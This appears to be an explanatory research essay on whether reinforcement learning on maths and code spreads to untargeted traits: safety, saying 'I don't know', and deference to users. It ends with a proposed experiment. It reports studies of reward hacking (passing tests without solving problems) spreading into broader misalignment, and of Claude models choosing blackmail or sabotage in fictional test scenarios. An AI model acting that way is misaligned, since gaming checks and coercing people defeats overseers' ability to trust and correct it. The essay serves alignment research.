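A maths checker does not score whether a model refuses harmful requests. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared six Qwen2.5 models trained with RLVR on maths or code to the models they started from. The comparison used about 1,400 prompts, including requests for hate speech and physically dangerous advice. One automatic grader scored the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 4, and another judged whether it was harmful.

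| Training | Average change in harm score | Average change in harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | −0.02 | −3.2 points |
| SFT | +0.83 | +24.8 points |

On average, then, RLVR barely changed how harmful the replies were, but individual models changed more. On the largest set of prompts, one RLVR run lowered the share of harmful replies from 62.6% to 38.0% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while another raised it from 9.9% to 15.7% in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Both changes are too large to be sampling error. The average change is close to zero partly because changes in opposite directions cancel.

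The comparison with SFT does not isolate the training method, because the two SFT models came from other research groups that had used their own data. Both models started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but on the same prompts one gave harmful replies 27.5% of the time and the other 50.3%. The choice of examples evidently matters a lot in SFT.

Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, which is the covariance rule with safety as the trait. When safe and unsafe replies are not equally likely to be correct, the researchers limit the possible change using the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far training has moved the probabilities:

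change in safety ≤ √(chi-squared divergence)

The limit is often too loose to be informative. For a model with 20% accuracy and a tilting factor of 9, the limit is 1.23, but a probability can never change by more than 1. The researchers' 7-billion-parameter runs used almost no penalty (β = 0.0001). At that setting, the limit at the optimum falls below 1 only on problems that the starting model already solves more than half the time.

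The theory applies to each prompt separately, and the training problems were not harmful requests. The experiments therefore measured how training on some prompts affects behavior on others, which the theory doesn't cover. The average change may have been small because the checker ignores the trait, or because training changed the model very little overall. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare training methods on the same problems and record how much each one changed the model.

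### Losing the habit of saying "I don't know"

Song and colleagues trained four models on solvable maths problems, and all four became less willing to decline unanswerable questions, though the training had included none. This is consistent with the fourth premise, because the reward discouraged abstention. The researchers told the model in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. Since every problem had an answer, that reply always scored 0, while a guess had some chance of scoring 1.

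Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 20% of the time, says "I don't know" 30% of the time and gives a wrong answer the other 50%. If training multiplies the weight of correct replies by 9, the weights become 180, 30 and 50, so "I don't know" falls to 30/260, or about 12%. Training reduces abstentions and wrong answers by the same factor, even though saying "I don't know" is more useful than making a confident mistake.

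The checker did penalize abstention, so its loss does not refute the premise. The model lost reward for declining solvable problems, then also stopped declining unsolvable ones, where declining was right. This shows that a penalty can change behavior on prompts other than those where the model incurred it.

The remedy, adding unanswerable problems that reward "I don't know", shows how much relevant training it may take to change a trait. When these problems made up 1% of the training set, they had little effect on any of the four models. At 10%, three of the models declined most unanswerable questions. The smallest, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, still declined only about 15% on average, but at 30% it declined about 90%. Similarly, a few user opinions scattered through a large set of maths problems might do little to reduce deference.

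These results give some support to the usefulness explanation, since a model trained only on solvable problems still relies on unreliable prompts. They do not show whether it also relies more on a user's suggested answer. Testing the trained models with prompts that include "I think the answer is B" would help answer this, especially if the models that learned to decline unanswerable questions were also less deferential.

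### When cheating spreads

Traits can also spread without being part of any rewarded reply. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) studied models that learned reward hacking in the company's own reinforcement learning tasks. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing what the task intended, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), these models became more broadly misaligned.

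The checker rewarded the cheating but did not score the wider misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour is better evidence against the fourth premise than the loss of abstention is. The covariance rule cannot predict the change, because it compares replies to the same prompt and the misbehaviour appeared in other situations. The lack of a score cannot explain the change by itself either, so something the model learned from cheating must have affected its behaviour elsewhere.

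The strength of the effect outside Anthropic's systems is less clear. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute looked for it in training that other researchers can inspect, publishing their code and models, and found some of it. They also tested a possible remedy called inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the cheat is acceptable, in the hope that it will not learn to misbehave more generally. In a reply to a reader, one of them agreed that low rates of misalignment and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much from these tests.

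The comparable risk for deference is a reward that favours something closely related to pleasing the user. An ordinary maths checker does not obviously do this, but the instruction-following and chat rewards used for OLMo 3 might.

### How far alignment training carries over

Anthropic has also studied spillover from training that deliberately targets good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional ethical dilemmas. They considered rewards that accidentally encouraged the behaviour, side effects of other training, and gaps in the safety training, and concluded that the gaps were largely responsible. Most of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools.

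They suggest that in unfamiliar situations a model falls back on expectations it learned in pretraining, including how an AI in a dramatic story would act. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Their suggestion resembles the silence explanation of deference, in which behaviour from an earlier stage persists in situations that later training does not cover.

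In these experiments, supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations much like the tests lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example replies also explained the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas, worked as well and led to better behaviour in a broader audit. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

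Kutasov and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller Claude model. The versions that had gone through the additional alignment training kept their advantage, which shows that effects of earlier stages can survive reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning tasks targeted harmlessness, so the result doesn't show that these effects survive a reward that ignores them. Repeating the experiment with only maths and coding tasks would be a better test of the fourth premise.

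Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less encouraging summary of Anthropic's experience. It reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often affected only narrow contexts. If training aimed directly at a trait often fails to change it elsewhere, it is not surprising that maths training usually leaves deference in place. However, cheating does spread, and nobody can yet reliably predict which learned behaviours will spread.

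### An experiment to separate the explanations

A direct test would start several RL-Zero runs from the same base model, such as OLMo 3 7B. Every run would use the same four-option maths problems, the same checker and the same number of updates. Only a sentence placed before each problem would differ:

- **No claim:** a neutral remark that names no answer.
- **Uninformative claim:** "I think the answer is B", with the named answer correct 25% of the time, as often as a random guess.
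- **Informative claim:** the same sentence, with the named answer correct 90% of the time.

If the model learned to give the user's claims the weight calculated earlier, the push would end at 0 in the run with uninformative claims and at about 3.3 logits in the run with informative ones. The actual values might differ, because a 0/1 reward depends only on the model's answer, not its confidence. Both runs would use the same wording, though, so a consistent difference between them would have to come from how often the user was right.

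Deference might survive because the checker ignores it or because reinforcement learning changes the model only slightly. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would also need to vary how much training changes the model while keeping the problems the same. They could fine-tune another copy of the base model on a teacher's solutions to the no-claim problems, stopping at the same accuracy as the reinforcement learning run. If Shenfeld and colleagues' result holds here, this copy would change more than the one trained with reinforcement learning.

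The table gives the predicted change in deference on new questions if each explanation were the only one at work.

| Explanation | No claim | No claim, SFT on a teacher's solutions | Uninformative claim | Informative claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | None | None | Falls | Rises |
| Small updates | Small | Larger | Depends on distance moved | Depends on distance moved |
| Usefulness | Rises | Rises | Falls | Rises |

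Researchers could test the role of earlier stages by repeating the no-claim run from the SFT and DPO versions of the same model. If those stages determine how the final model gives in to users, each run should preserve the pattern of the version it started from. It would be especially informative to measure how often each model gives in to a bare objection, because base models mostly resist and released assistants often do not.

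The tests should cover questions of opinion and subjects other than maths, and should use both plain speaker labels and the chat template. They should also include correct suggestions, to catch models that reject whatever a user says. Researchers would need to record item maps, averages, and the KL divergence from the starting model on the training problems.

Several training runs per condition are essential, unlike in the published RL-Zero comparisons. With 1,000 test questions and a deference rate of 40%, the standard error from sampling questions is about 1.5 percentage points, but two training runs on the same data could differ by more than that.

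One more run would test the usefulness explanation more directly. Its problems would include no user opinions, but 10% to 30% would lack necessary information, and the checker would reward the model for pointing that out. Of the explanations in the table, only usefulness predicts that this training would make the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer.
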